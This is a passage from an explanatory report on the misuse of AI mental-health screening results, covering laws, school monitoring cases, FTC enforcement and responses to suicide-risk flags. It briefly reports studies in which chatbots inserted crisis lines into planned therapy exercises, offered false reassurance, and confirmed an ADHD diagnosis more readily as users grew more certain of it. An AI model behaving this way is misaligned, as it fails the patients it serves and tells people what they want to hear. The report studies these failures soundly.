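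## Limiting foreseeable misuse of the results

Even if a clinic promises patients that only its own team will see their results, other people will want them, and some will use them for purposes the tool was not built for. The clinic and the developer can predict most of these uses, so they should plan for them before screening begins.

### What a maker has to foresee

Foreseeable misuse is use outside a tool's stated purpose that its maker could reasonably have expected. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, extends it to any unintended use that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The EU's AI Act has nearly the same test. Its *Article 3*, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a system's intended purpose as whatever the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Foreseeable misuse under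 the Act is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable behavior or a connection to another system. People can misuse a tool without meaning harm, as when a hurried doctor reads a score as a diagnosis or a manager looks at it before deciding on a promotion.

Under Recital 65 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems should identify and reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of proper use. Article 9 makes this a duty and ranks the remedies. The provider should first remove risks by design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for those that remain, and then inform and train deployers. ISO 14971 uses the same order. A ban in the terms of use is only information, so it doesn't excuse a provider that could have prevented the misuse by design. Teichmann's *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* adds that the measures must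 reflect the state of the art, so the standard will rise as better safeguards become common.

*How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that some makers of general-purpose assistants have excluded high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies to reduce their duties under the Act. An article of the same title from CEE Legal Matters gives arguments for and against this approach. The argument for it is that an assistant has no specific purpose, so most of the responsibility should pass to the deployer who chooses a risky one. The argument against it is that a provider that excludes a use in its policy has admitted that the system can do it. The first argument is convincing when a clinic builds its own screening tool on a general model, because the Act treats a deployer who gives a system a new high-risk purpose as its provider. It is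 weaker when millions of ordinary users ask an assistant whether they are depressed and its maker can see that they do.

### Employers and insurers

The clearest case involving an employer is older than language models. Rent-A-Center, an American chain of shops, required employees who wanted promotion to take a set of tests that included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which psychologists use to help diagnose mental disorders. Steven Karraker and his two brothers sued, and the company replied that it was only measuring personality. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that the test was a medical examination and that the company had broken the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) by using it.

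No comparable ruling involves a language model, and the fear that employers will use a model's depression score against their staff is still a prediction. The prediction is reasonable because a model can read messages the employee has already written, so the employee doesn't need to take a test.

Misuse by insurers has mostly been predicted rather than observed. American health insurers cannot legally charge people more for a past illness, but life and disability insurers can generally ask about mental health and would be interested in a screening score. The possibility of misuse may do harm even if no insurer ever obtains a score, because people who expect an insurer to see their results have a reason to refuse screening.

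### Schools

Thousands of American school districts already use software to monitor what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs that they may hurt themselves or others, according to *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complains that Gaggle, one of the main suppliers, keeps the workings of its software secret, so outsiders can't tell how closely it resembles a modern language model.

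Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework. One student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Gaggle says trained staff check flagged material before reporting it, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. If so, these false alarms remained after human review. The figures leave out any pupils in trouble whom the software missed, and the officials who judged the alerts were not clinicians.

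In another district, nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of those enrolled, triggered an alert between October 2023 and October 2024. At one arts school, about one in four did, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the Associated Press and the Seattle Times republished by Value the Markets. A tool that flags a quarter of an arts school is mostly finding pupils who write about dark subjects, as art students often do.

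A counselor in that district said that alerts let her meet students she might not otherwise have met, and Lawrence officials say the software has caught dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Gaggle's claim to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023 is much weaker evidence, since the company devised the measure itself. The damage from a wrong alert depends on who acts on it, and an alert that leads to a kind conversation does little.

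In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat linked to her school email account. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court then put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the product was intended to help before a problem reached the police, and that the school had not used it that way.

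This misuse was foreseeable because Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so a company selling alerts there could expect some of them to end in arrests. The girl's message was a supposed threat, not a sign of illness, but suicide alerts can have similar consequences. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations.

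Nine current and former Lawrence students sued their district in August 2025, alleging searches of all students' expression "without any suspicion" of wrongdoing (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*). *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* (Smith) reports that the district asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly because it had stopped using the monitoring product Gaggle, but did not tell the court that it had moved to a similar product, ManagedMethods. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the judge later ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees for delaying its answers to their records requests. That ruling did not decide whether the monitoring was lawful. A jury trial on the wider case is due in January 2027.

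On October 29, 2014, the Samaritans, a British charity that runs a suicide helpline, launched an app called Samaritans Radar. Anyone could sign up, and the app would scan the tweets of every account they followed, without those people's consent, and email them when it found phrases that suggested distress. Critics predicted that a stalker or bully could use the alerts to learn when a victim was at their lowest. The charity could easily have predicted this before the launch. It suspended the app after nine days and closed it for good in March 2015.

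### Companies that sell or reuse the data

The evidence is stronger for commercial misuse. BetterHelp, an online counseling service, asks new customers to fill in a questionnaire about topics such as depression, suicidal thoughts and medication. It promised to use this information only for limited purposes, such as counseling. In March 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that BetterHelp had given customers' email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. The FTC also alleged that BetterHelp had Facebook use people's history of therapy to find others like them, which brought in tens of thousands of paying customers. BetterHelp put no limits on what the recipients did with the data.

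BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million in refunds, and the FTC finalized its order in July 2023. The order bans the company from sharing health data for advertising and requires it to tell recipients to delete the data it had shared. The refunds went to people who had signed up between August 2017 and December 2020, so the remedy came years after BetterHelp had shared their answers.

Cerebral, an online mental-health provider, settled similar charges in April 2024. According to the FTC, tracking tools on its website and apps sent information about nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. Cerebral also carelessly mailed postcards without envelopes to more than 6,000 patients, with wording that appeared to reveal their diagnoses, and let former employees keep access to patients' records for much of 2021. It agreed to nearly $5.1 million in refunds and a $10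 million penalty, of which it had to pay only $2 million because it could not afford the rest.

The practice may have continued elsewhere. In July 2026 the FTC sued Hims & Hers, a telehealth company, alleging that it shared customers' health information with Meta, Snap and others. The company treats mental health conditions, among others, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's analysis, *FTC and State Enforcement Action Highlights Expanding Privacy Risks for Digital Health* (2026). Five more states joined the suit in November, the FTC announced. No court has ruled on the allegations.

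None of these cases was mainly about a language model. The closest one that is concerns the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people chat with invented personalities, some of which may present themselves as psychologists or therapists. On October 14, 2026, Massachusetts and other states asked the bankruptcy court to protect users in any sale of the business. Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points out that the company holds private conversations about users' mental health and relationships. A buyer could run a screening model on these conversations and label people who had never asked for an assessment. This harm is only predicted, because the states acted before any sale, but existing technology would be enough to cause it.

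### Clinics that treat a score as a diagnosis

NarxCare, which American doctors and pharmacists consult about opioid prescriptions, gives each patient a score for the risk of an overdose. Its maker says that the score should not replace a doctor's judgment. In 2021 Wired described a woman in severe pain whose hospital stopped her opioids and whose gynecologist then dropped her as a patient because of her score. She found that the program had apparently counted drugs prescribed for her two dogs. Her doctors had treated a score meant to prompt further checks as proof of addiction, a psychiatric diagnosis.

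A business can design its service so that an intake form alone leads to a prescription. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Hims & Hers* (2026) alleges that customers who accepted a "free consult" received recurring prescriptions based solely on an online intake form. The allegation is unproven and not specific to mental health.

No one has yet documented a clinic that diagnosed patients from a language model's research score, but some researchers make that mistake easy. *MDD-Thinker* (Sha, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents its model as a tool for diagnosing major depression, with an accuracy of 0.83. The researchers built the model from the records of volunteers in UK Biobank, a large medical database, and took the labels mainly from diagnostic codes and people's own reports. They excluded anyone who also had anxiety or bipolar disorder. For the training material, they kept only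 cases that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 all classified correctly.

A clinic can't filter out difficult cases the way a dataset can. Telling depression from bipolar disorder matters a great deal because antidepressants alone can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder, and a model trained without bipolar patients hasn't learned to tell the two apart. If the test cases were filtered in the same way as the training cases, the accuracy figure also overstates how well the model would perform in a clinic. A clinician who read only the title and the headline number wouldn't know about these problems.

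### Patients who shape their answers

Patients sometimes hide symptoms because they know who will read the answers. In a 2011 study, US Army researchers compared soldiers' answers on the routine post-deployment health screen with answers from soldiers in the same brigade on an anonymous survey. Soldiers reported depression, PTSD and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often in the anonymous survey. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which service members avoided care altogether because they feared for their careers or security clearances.

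Some people want a diagnosis for the advantages it brings. In the American college admissions scandal of 2019, organizer William Singer told the lawyer Gordon Caplan that his daughter should seem slower than she was when a psychologist assessed her for a learning disability, because the diagnosis would get her extra time on an admissions test. Caplan pleaded guilty to fraud over the wider scheme, which included paying to have her test answers corrected, and was sentenced to one month in prison.

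Neither example involved a language model, and there is no documented case of a patient tailoring their answers to get a particular result from one. But it would not be hard, because the PHQ-9's questions and cut-offs are public and a chatbot can explain which replies lead to a high score. A psychologist might notice that a patient's story doesn't hold together, while the chatbots in Qin's ADHD experiment became more likely to confirm the diagnosis as users merely grew more certain of it.

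People have a strong reason to shape their answers when a screening score determines whether they get extra exam time, a prescription or a posting, but little reason when the screen leads only to a conversation. It would be wrong to respond by treating patients as liars. Deployers can remove most of the temptation by never using the score to determine any outcome.

### What each safeguard stops

The easiest safeguard is to leave out functions that would enable misuse. A developer can decline to build a list of employees by name, refuse to report on teams so small that a manager could identify their members, and send results only to a named clinician's account. These limits stop a deployer from gradually adding new uses. A limit that the deployer only promises to follow is much weaker. Lawrence administrators agreed to exempt student journalists from monitoring, but the students allege that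 the district never honored the exemption, according to Schneider.

An insurer or a new doctor who finds an unconfirmed "PHQ-9: 14" from three years ago in a patient's medical record may take it for a diagnosis. To prevent this, a clinic can leave unconfirmed scores out of the main record and instead record what the clinician concluded after talking to the patient. But someone investigating a bad decision needs to know what the tool reported. A reasonable compromise is a separate file, open to few people, that holds the score, the date, the version of the tool and a note that nobody has confirmed the result. In the United States, a clinic can't get stronger protection by filing the score under psychotherapy notes, because the privacy rules exclude test results from that category.

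Access logs record who opened a result and when. If someone reads the logs, they deter curious colleagues and help identify those who look anyway. But they don't block access. Cerebral needed to close former employees' accounts, because a log would only have recorded their visits. Logs also don't stop people who are allowed to see a result from misusing it.

Deletion is the only one of these measures that protects against misuse by a future owner, since a company can't sell data it no longer has. The FTC required both BetterHelp and Cerebral to adopt data retention schedules. But deletion doesn't remove copies that a company has already shared, and a model may retain traces of the text it was trained on. Clinics must also legally keep treatment records for years, so deletion is better suited to raw conversations, and to the screening scores of people who never became patients, than to the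 rest of the file.

Bandara and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by running the tool on the user's own phone. Three small models, Gemma, Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2, each assess the conversation, and another program on the phone combines their answers, so nothing goes to a server. They report accuracy comparable to that of their earlier server-based system and describe the protection as "architectural rather than contractual". This design would have prevented the kind of sharing that the FTC alleged against BetterHelp and Cerebral, and it would leave no store of conversations to sell in a bankruptcy.

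The phone can't protect its owner from someone who can demand to see it, such as a parent, a violent partner or a commanding officer. It also offers little privacy if it belongs to an employer or a school. And if no data are sent back to the developer, the developer can't easily find out how often the tool is wrong. This matters more for a model compressed to fit a phone, because compressing a model and changing its software altered about a fifth of the decisions in Lin's test.

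Contracts can forbid misuse that engineering can't prevent. A clinic should forbid its supplier from selling the data or training models on it, and should require the supplier to impose the same terms on its subcontractors. The FTC's complaint against BetterHelp was based partly on the lack of such limits. Patients usually can't enforce a contract between a clinic and a supplier, though, and a bankrupt supplier may be unable to pay damages for breaking one. American bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal information that would contradict the seller's privacy policy, and it provides for an independent ombudsman to advise the court. This protection therefore depends on what the policy says.

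### The European ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the medical exception covers only uses such as certified devices for treatment, and a system that looks for burnout or depression across a workplace or school is banned.

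The guidelines also leave a large gap, because they apply the ban only to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. The ban therefore covers a voice agent that judges how depressed an employee sounds, but apparently not a language model that reads only the words of the employee's emails. This distinction makes little sense from the employee's point of view, and it may not last, since the clause of Article 5 that bans inferring emotions doesn't mention biometric data and the guidelines don't bind the courts. A text-only tool that evaluates workers or pupils may still count as high-risk, but the duties for those uses begin only in December 2027.

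### Health-privacy law and consumer apps

Under American health-privacy law, protection depends on who holds the information. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health plans, the clearinghouses that process claims, and providers who bill electronically, along with their contractors. It does not cover most consumer apps (Moen, 2026, *ai therapy apps and your privacy*). HIPAA can therefore protect a PHQ-9 score in a clinic but not the same score in an app on the patient's phone. It also doesn't apply to an ordinary employer's personnel files.

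The FTC covers part of this gap. It can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, as BetterHelp and Cerebral allegedly did, but an app whose policy says it sells data has broken no promise. The agency also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires certain health apps to tell users, the FTC and sometimes the media about a breach. Loyola University Chicago's *FTC has Health Apps and Wearable Tech Vendors in its Sight* describes how the FTC came to treat deliberate sharing without the user's permission, as well as hacking, as a breach.

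In September 2026 the FTC withdrew the 2021 policy statement that had extended its breach notification rule to health apps. Apps are not now exempt, though a headline such as CyberScoop's *FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers* could give that impression. According to ASHE's *FTC rescinds policy statement extending breach notification rule to apps, devices*, the agency explained that its 2024 update of the rule had replaced the statement, and Carlton Fields' *4 Tips for Health Tech Apps* confirms that the update wrote the same position into the rule itself. However, the rule covers only apps that can draw data from more than one source, a condition the FTC set out in 2021, so a website that only asks nine questions may not qualify. The rule also only requires companies to notify people after a breach has happened.

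Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers about someone, including a model's guess that they are depressed. Utah restricts what the makers of mental-health chatbots may do with users' data. In the European Union, the GDPR applies to both apps and clinics and requires a specific purpose for any use of the data. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Italy fined the company behind the companion chatbot Replika €5 million under the GDPR.

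### Disability discrimination law

Discrimination law governs what an employer does with a result, wherever the result came from. Under the ADA, an American employer may not ask about disabilities or require a medical examination before making a job offer. After an offer, it may do so only if it treats all new staff in that kind of job the same way. Examinations of existing staff must be job-related and necessary to the business. Because the Rent-A-Center ruling depended on what the test could reveal, a language model that screens for depression would probably count as a medical examination, though no court has decided this. Britain's Equality Act similarly bars most health questions before a job offer.

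The ADA also protects people whom an employer wrongly regards as disabled. Most of the people a screening tool flags for depression in an ordinary workforce are not depressed, and an employer that dismissed one of them could not defend itself by showing that the tool had made a mistake.

Discrimination is hard to prove because an applicant who hears only that the company chose someone else has no way of knowing that a model scored their cover letter. The ADA also leaves insurers room to price the risks of illness. Laws against discrimination therefore work best alongside measures that keep the score from reaching the employer or insurer at all.

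### Misuse warnings in research papers

Researchers often attach a warning about misuse to the tools they publish. *BALMS* (Wu, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could estimate people's mood, stress and anxiety from their phone and smartwatch data. Its ethics statement describes such systems as support for clinicians' decisions and warns that unsupervised profiling could cause false reassurance or needless anxiety. Earlier, though, the paper gives the purpose as feedback to users between clinic visits. It could therefore be quoted both for and against a company that wanted to show scores directly to users.

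Neither passage is binding, because people agree to nothing by reading a paper, and common open-source licenses let them use the code for any lawful purpose. The AI Act exempts systems built solely for research, so its duties fall on whoever later turns the work into a product. Some licenses forbid certain uses, and a user who violates the terms loses the right to use the model. But to enforce those terms, the researchers would have to discover the violation and sue, and they can't see how someone uses the model on their own computer.

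The paper's results are a better deterrent to misuse than its ethics statement. In the main test, Wu and colleagues used 40 combinations of model and method to predict students' weekly anxiety scores, and none did better than predicting the average score for everyone. An employer that used one of these systems on its staff's fitness-tracker data would learn no more than by assuming that everyone was equally anxious.

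Researchers who want their warning to be binding can release the model only to people who sign an agreement that names the permitted use and forbids passing the model on. Fewer people can then check the work, but the restriction is usually justified for a model that gives individuals a psychiatric label. Researchers can still publish the test code and error rates for everyone.

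## Responding when the tool flags a risk of suicide

A depression score can wait for an appointment later in the week, but a flag for suicide risk may need a response within minutes. The deployer has to choose that response before switching the tool on, and plan for most flags to be wrong.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a tool with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens 100,000 people, 100 of whom will attempt suicide over the following year. It flags 80 of the 100 and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 4,995 of the other 99,900 people. Because attempts are so rare, only 80 of its 5,075 flags are right, or fewer than 2%.

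Real prediction tools do worse than the one in the example. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of programs that predicted suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the programs found only about 45% of the people who later died by suicide or harmed themselves. Studies that compared selected cases with selected controls reported a sensitivity of 82% for self-harm, but that design tends to exaggerate accuracy. At 45% sensitivity, the tool in the example would find 45 people and still raise 4,995 false alarms.

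Flags are more often right in groups at higher risk. Spittal and colleagues calculated what would happen if a flag multiplied the odds of the outcome by ten, slightly more than the pooled result for the programs. In the general population, 0.1% of people flagged would die by suicide within a year. Among people who had just left hospital after treatment for self-harm, 17% of those flagged would. Clinicians usually need to know about the next few days, and flags would be right less often over that period because far fewer people come to harm in a few days than in a year.

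The review concludes that such programs are too inaccurate for screening or for choosing who gets intensive treatment. It recommends that hospitals assess the needs of every patient treated for self-harm, help with the risk factors that can change, and provide follow-up care. A clinic that offered help only to flagged patients would turn away more than half of those who most needed it.

A language model in a conversation often has an easier task than programs that predict suicide attempts, because it only has to notice when someone has written that they want to die. A flag for such a statement is correct about what the person said even if they never attempt suicide, and many people who count as false alarms because they make no attempt would still welcome a question about how they are. Other flags are wrong about both what the person means and whether they will attempt suicide, for example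 when the user is writing a novel or quoting a song.

### When a weak flag is worth acting on

In the example, about 2% of flags are correct, or one for every 62 false alarms, so an action does more good than harm only if its average benefit to a person at risk is more than 62 times its average harm to someone wrongly flagged. A kind question easily meets this standard, since it takes most people a few seconds to answer and may start a conversation that saves a life. Sending police to all 5,075 people flagged would mean 4,995 visits to people who were not going to attempt suicide. Many would be frightened or humiliated, and some might be detained or hurt.

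It is sensible to start with the mildest response and escalate only when the person's own answers justify it. Suppose someone's reply to a direct question multiplies the odds by ten again, from 80:4,995 to 800:4,995. The probability is then 14%, which is ample reason for a clinician to call the same day but still far from showing that the person is in danger tonight.

| Step | Benefit | Harm of a false alarm | Privacy cost | Staffing |
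|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | The person can explain what they meant | Brief annoyance | A sensitive answer to store or delete | None |
| Show a helpline | A trained listener is available at once | The person may feel brushed off | Almost none | None, if the helpline has capacity |
| Offer a human | Someone can listen and judge the danger | An unneeded conversation, which the person can refuse | The person chooses what to share | Staff on duty whenever the tool runs |
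| Alert a trained reviewer | A person can spot fiction, jokes and misreadings | Little, if the reviewer does nothing further | A stranger reads private messages | Reviewers day and night |
| Tell a family member | Someone close can check on the person | Conflict, punishment or lost trust | A relative learns what the person may have hidden | Reviewers, and someone to advise the family |
| Call emergency services | Help reaches a person who can't or won't seek it | A frightening visit, detention or violence | Police learn the person's identity, address and state of mind | A trained decision-maker at all hours |

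The deployer need not take the steps in order. Someone who says they are about to attempt suicide, or have already hurt themselves, needs emergency help immediately. The decision to call for help is then based on the person's own statement, which is much stronger evidence than a screening score.

### Asking, and pointing to a helpline

A 2014 review of 13 studies found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people whom researchers had asked about them, though some clinics avoid asking for fear of planting the idea. A plain question, such as "Are you having thoughts of suicide?", shows the person that they can answer honestly.

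Models have often failed to be this direct. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs in Response to High-Risk Mental Health Disclosures* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on statements about suicide, violence, abuse, neglect and psychosis that would oblige an American therapist to stop and assess the danger. Clinicians scored 30 replies from each model on whether they named the danger, expressed concern, encouraged the person to seek help, gave a specific resource such as a telephone number, and invited the person to keep talking.

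Claude 3.7 did best overall and named the danger every time. GPT-4.1 expressed concern in every reply but named the danger in fewer than half. When someone reported hearing voices that told them to do awful things, it apologized and said it was unable to provide the support they needed. Shah and colleagues judged that no model met a satisfactory clinical standard. These models are all now old, and each answered a prompt only once, so the study doesn't show how much a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next.

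Inconsistency was the main problem in a test of ChatGPT Health, a service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give the public health advice. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts and ran each in 16 versions that changed details such as race and sex. A banner with the American crisis line, 988, appeared for 4 of the 14 descriptions but never for any version of the other 10. It also appeared less reliably when patients had a particular method in mind, although having a method is a reason for more concern.

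In one description, a 27-year-old man sought help for weeks of suicidal thoughts, and ChatGPT Health showed the banner in all 16 versions. When the researchers added normal blood-test results, which had no bearing on his danger, the banner never appeared. ChatGPT Health still told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians who set the standard considered acceptable, but it gave him no telephone number to call that night. A deployer can easily run the same kind of test by adding harmless details to a set of alarming messages and checking whether the helpline still appears.

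Newer results are mixed. Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that rates media for families, found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit statements about suicide but still often failed to recognize other mental-health conditions in teenagers. *Large language models for late-life depression*, published in September 2026, tested replies about depression in older people. ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 replies, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese assistant Doubao in 4. Many of the other replies were partly adequate, as the typical score on the study's completeness scale was 4 for ChatGPT and Gemini and 3 for Doubao.

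Models also have trouble judging how serious a risk is. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reviewed 11 studies and found that chatbots agreed with experts about the most and least dangerous questions but distinguished poorly between the levels in the middle. In one study, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran described to it, regardless of the danger. In another, none of 29 commercial chatbot agents responded adequately to a crisis. The review attributes good results to clinical design rather than to the underlying model, but its main example is a chatbot that its developers assessed partly on ease of use and satisfaction. Whatever causes these errors, a deployer shouldn't let the tool sort people into "medium" and "high" risk and give the medium group less attention.

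Some clinicians argue that models can also be too quick to offer a helpline. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment for PTSD in which patients deliberately recount a traumatic memory. The models scored at least 0.91 out of 1 for acknowledging the patient's feelings, but in the most severe scenarios three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for responding in a way that suited the treatment. They calmed patients who were supposed to stay with the memory, offered false reassurance and inserted crisis lines into planned exercises. The paper attributes this to training that rewards replies people rate as helpful and safe.

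Three other language models did the scoring, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. The experiment also concerned therapy, in which a clinician has already judged that the patient can tolerate distress. No clinician has made that judgment for someone using an unsupervised screening chatbot, so the chatbot should show the helpline whenever the risk is unclear. It can still avoid the clumsiness the paper describes. If a patient mentions an attempt ten years ago, the chatbot can ask whether they have suicidal thoughts now, show the number and continue the conversation. Reciting the number and ending the conversation may discourage the person from mentioning the subject again.

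### Bringing in a person

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later died by suicide. If the tool gives a helpline number, the user still has to contact the helpline, which they may be unable to do. Offering to connect them to a person immediately in the same window removes a step.

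A clinic that screened 1,000 people a month with the tool in the example would get about 51 flags, of which perhaps one would be correct. Calling everyone flagged would take 17 hours a month at 20 minutes per call, which most clinics could manage. Having someone available when a flag arrives at night is harder. A clinic without night staff should screen only during working hours, or arrange cover with a crisis service and tell patients about it.

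The numbers are very different for a general assistant. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each person, the work would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 full-time staff, before counting false alarms. OpenAI also acknowledged that its model fell short in 9% of deliberately difficult test conversations, a rate that should not be applied to the 1.2 million.

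OpenAI uses human reviewers for a much smaller group, users who have linked their account to a parent or named a trusted contact. Software picks out worrying conversations, and what the company calls a small team of specially trained people decides whether to send an alert. This prevents some false alarms, since a person can recognize when the worrying text is part of a short story, but the reviewers don't see conversations that the software misses.

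### Telling a parent or a trusted person

OpenAI and Character.AI both gave parents more control in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) notes that Character.AI introduced its parental controls in March. Anthropic took a more limited approach in December, announcing that Claude would show a banner with helplines if a separate program detected possible suicidal thoughts.

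In September 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents who have linked their accounts with their teenager's. If reviewers see signs of acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the announcement, says that some alerts will be false but that it is better to act than to stay silent. In August 2026, the company extended the alerts to eating disorders, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

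That defense is reasonable for most families, because the usual result of a false alarm is an awkward conversation between parent and child. It is weaker when the parent is the reason for the child's distress. One character that Common Sense Media invented to test the alerts was a 14-year-old living with an abusive father, and an alert would have gone to the father. A deployer that plans to contact families should ask young people beforehand which adult they would want it to contact.

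Since May 2026, ChatGPT users over 18 have been able to choose to nominate one adult as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), when the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then look at the case, which OpenAI tries to do in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way, with advice on how to check in but no transcript.

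The design respects patient autonomy better than an alert to someone the user did not choose, and the warning gives the user a chance to speak first. However, people have to set it up before they need it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that someone in a crisis may find the set-up difficult. A clinic can solve this by asking for a contact during the consent conversation.

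Alerts to parents can arrive late or not at all. In Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers created more than a dozen accounts with stated ages from 13 to 17 and linked each to a parent. They then held conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour, all of which included explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert. Separate tests that ran for weeks produced four alerts. Before the launch of the teenage version, one arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and another after three days. After the launch, both arrived within an hour. None of these alerts gave the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether it had happened an hour or a day earlier.

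Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious a single one is. OpenAI replied that alerts work only after a parent's and teenager's accounts have been linked for about three hours. Some of the test accounts had been linked that long and others had not, and Common Sense Media stands by its interpretation. The complete lack of alerts is still troubling, but the conclusion about account history rests on very few accounts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes the failure look more precisely measured than it was. The 450 prompts came from one account, only 251 of them called for crisis resources, and parents would not want 251 alerts about one child.

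OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing figures. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions "encouraging engagement" from families but gives no number. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists open questions, including how fast alerts arrive, how many the system misses and how many families have linked accounts. A smaller service can respond much faster. Common Sense Media reports that in its tests of mental-health apps built for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a telephone call to a parent within 15 minutes. But a specialist design doesn't guarantee safety. In Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), testers rated one of five AI therapy apps an unacceptable risk.

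### Calling the police

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later, it was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to a teenager's life and could not reach a parent. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "It may be very reasonable for us to call authorities". At the time, OpenAI had no written policy on which authorities to call or what would trigger a call. The Trusted Contact announcement of May 2026 describes ChatGPT encouraging users to call emergency services themselves.

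An emergency call can save someone who is alone and has already attempted suicide. But in many places it brings police officers, who may make things worse. In *Competencies required when police patrol officers encounter people in suicidal crisis*, a Swedish study from 2026, a panel of experts rated how important it is for officers to understand that their own behavior can aggravate a crisis, and the average was 4.8 out of 5. Yet about a quarter of American officers have had no training in responding to suicide risk, according to *Equitable suicide prevention for youth impacted by the juvenile legal system*. In *Reconsidering calling 911*, a clinician describes warning families, particularly those from racial minorities, that the risks of involving police include "getting shot and killed".

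A police visit doesn't reliably lead to treatment. *Role of the police in linking individuals experiencing mental health crises* followed 321 people and found that officers handled about half the cases without contacting any care service and contacted mental-health services in 27%. Police also already detain many people who have talked about suicide but not attempted it. *Police involvement, characteristics and outcomes of place of safety referrals* examined people whom police in the Scottish Highlands had detained for a mental-health assessment, and found that 73% had voiced suicidal thoughts and 7% had made an attempt. Software that reported every expression of suicidal thoughts to the police could multiply such detentions.

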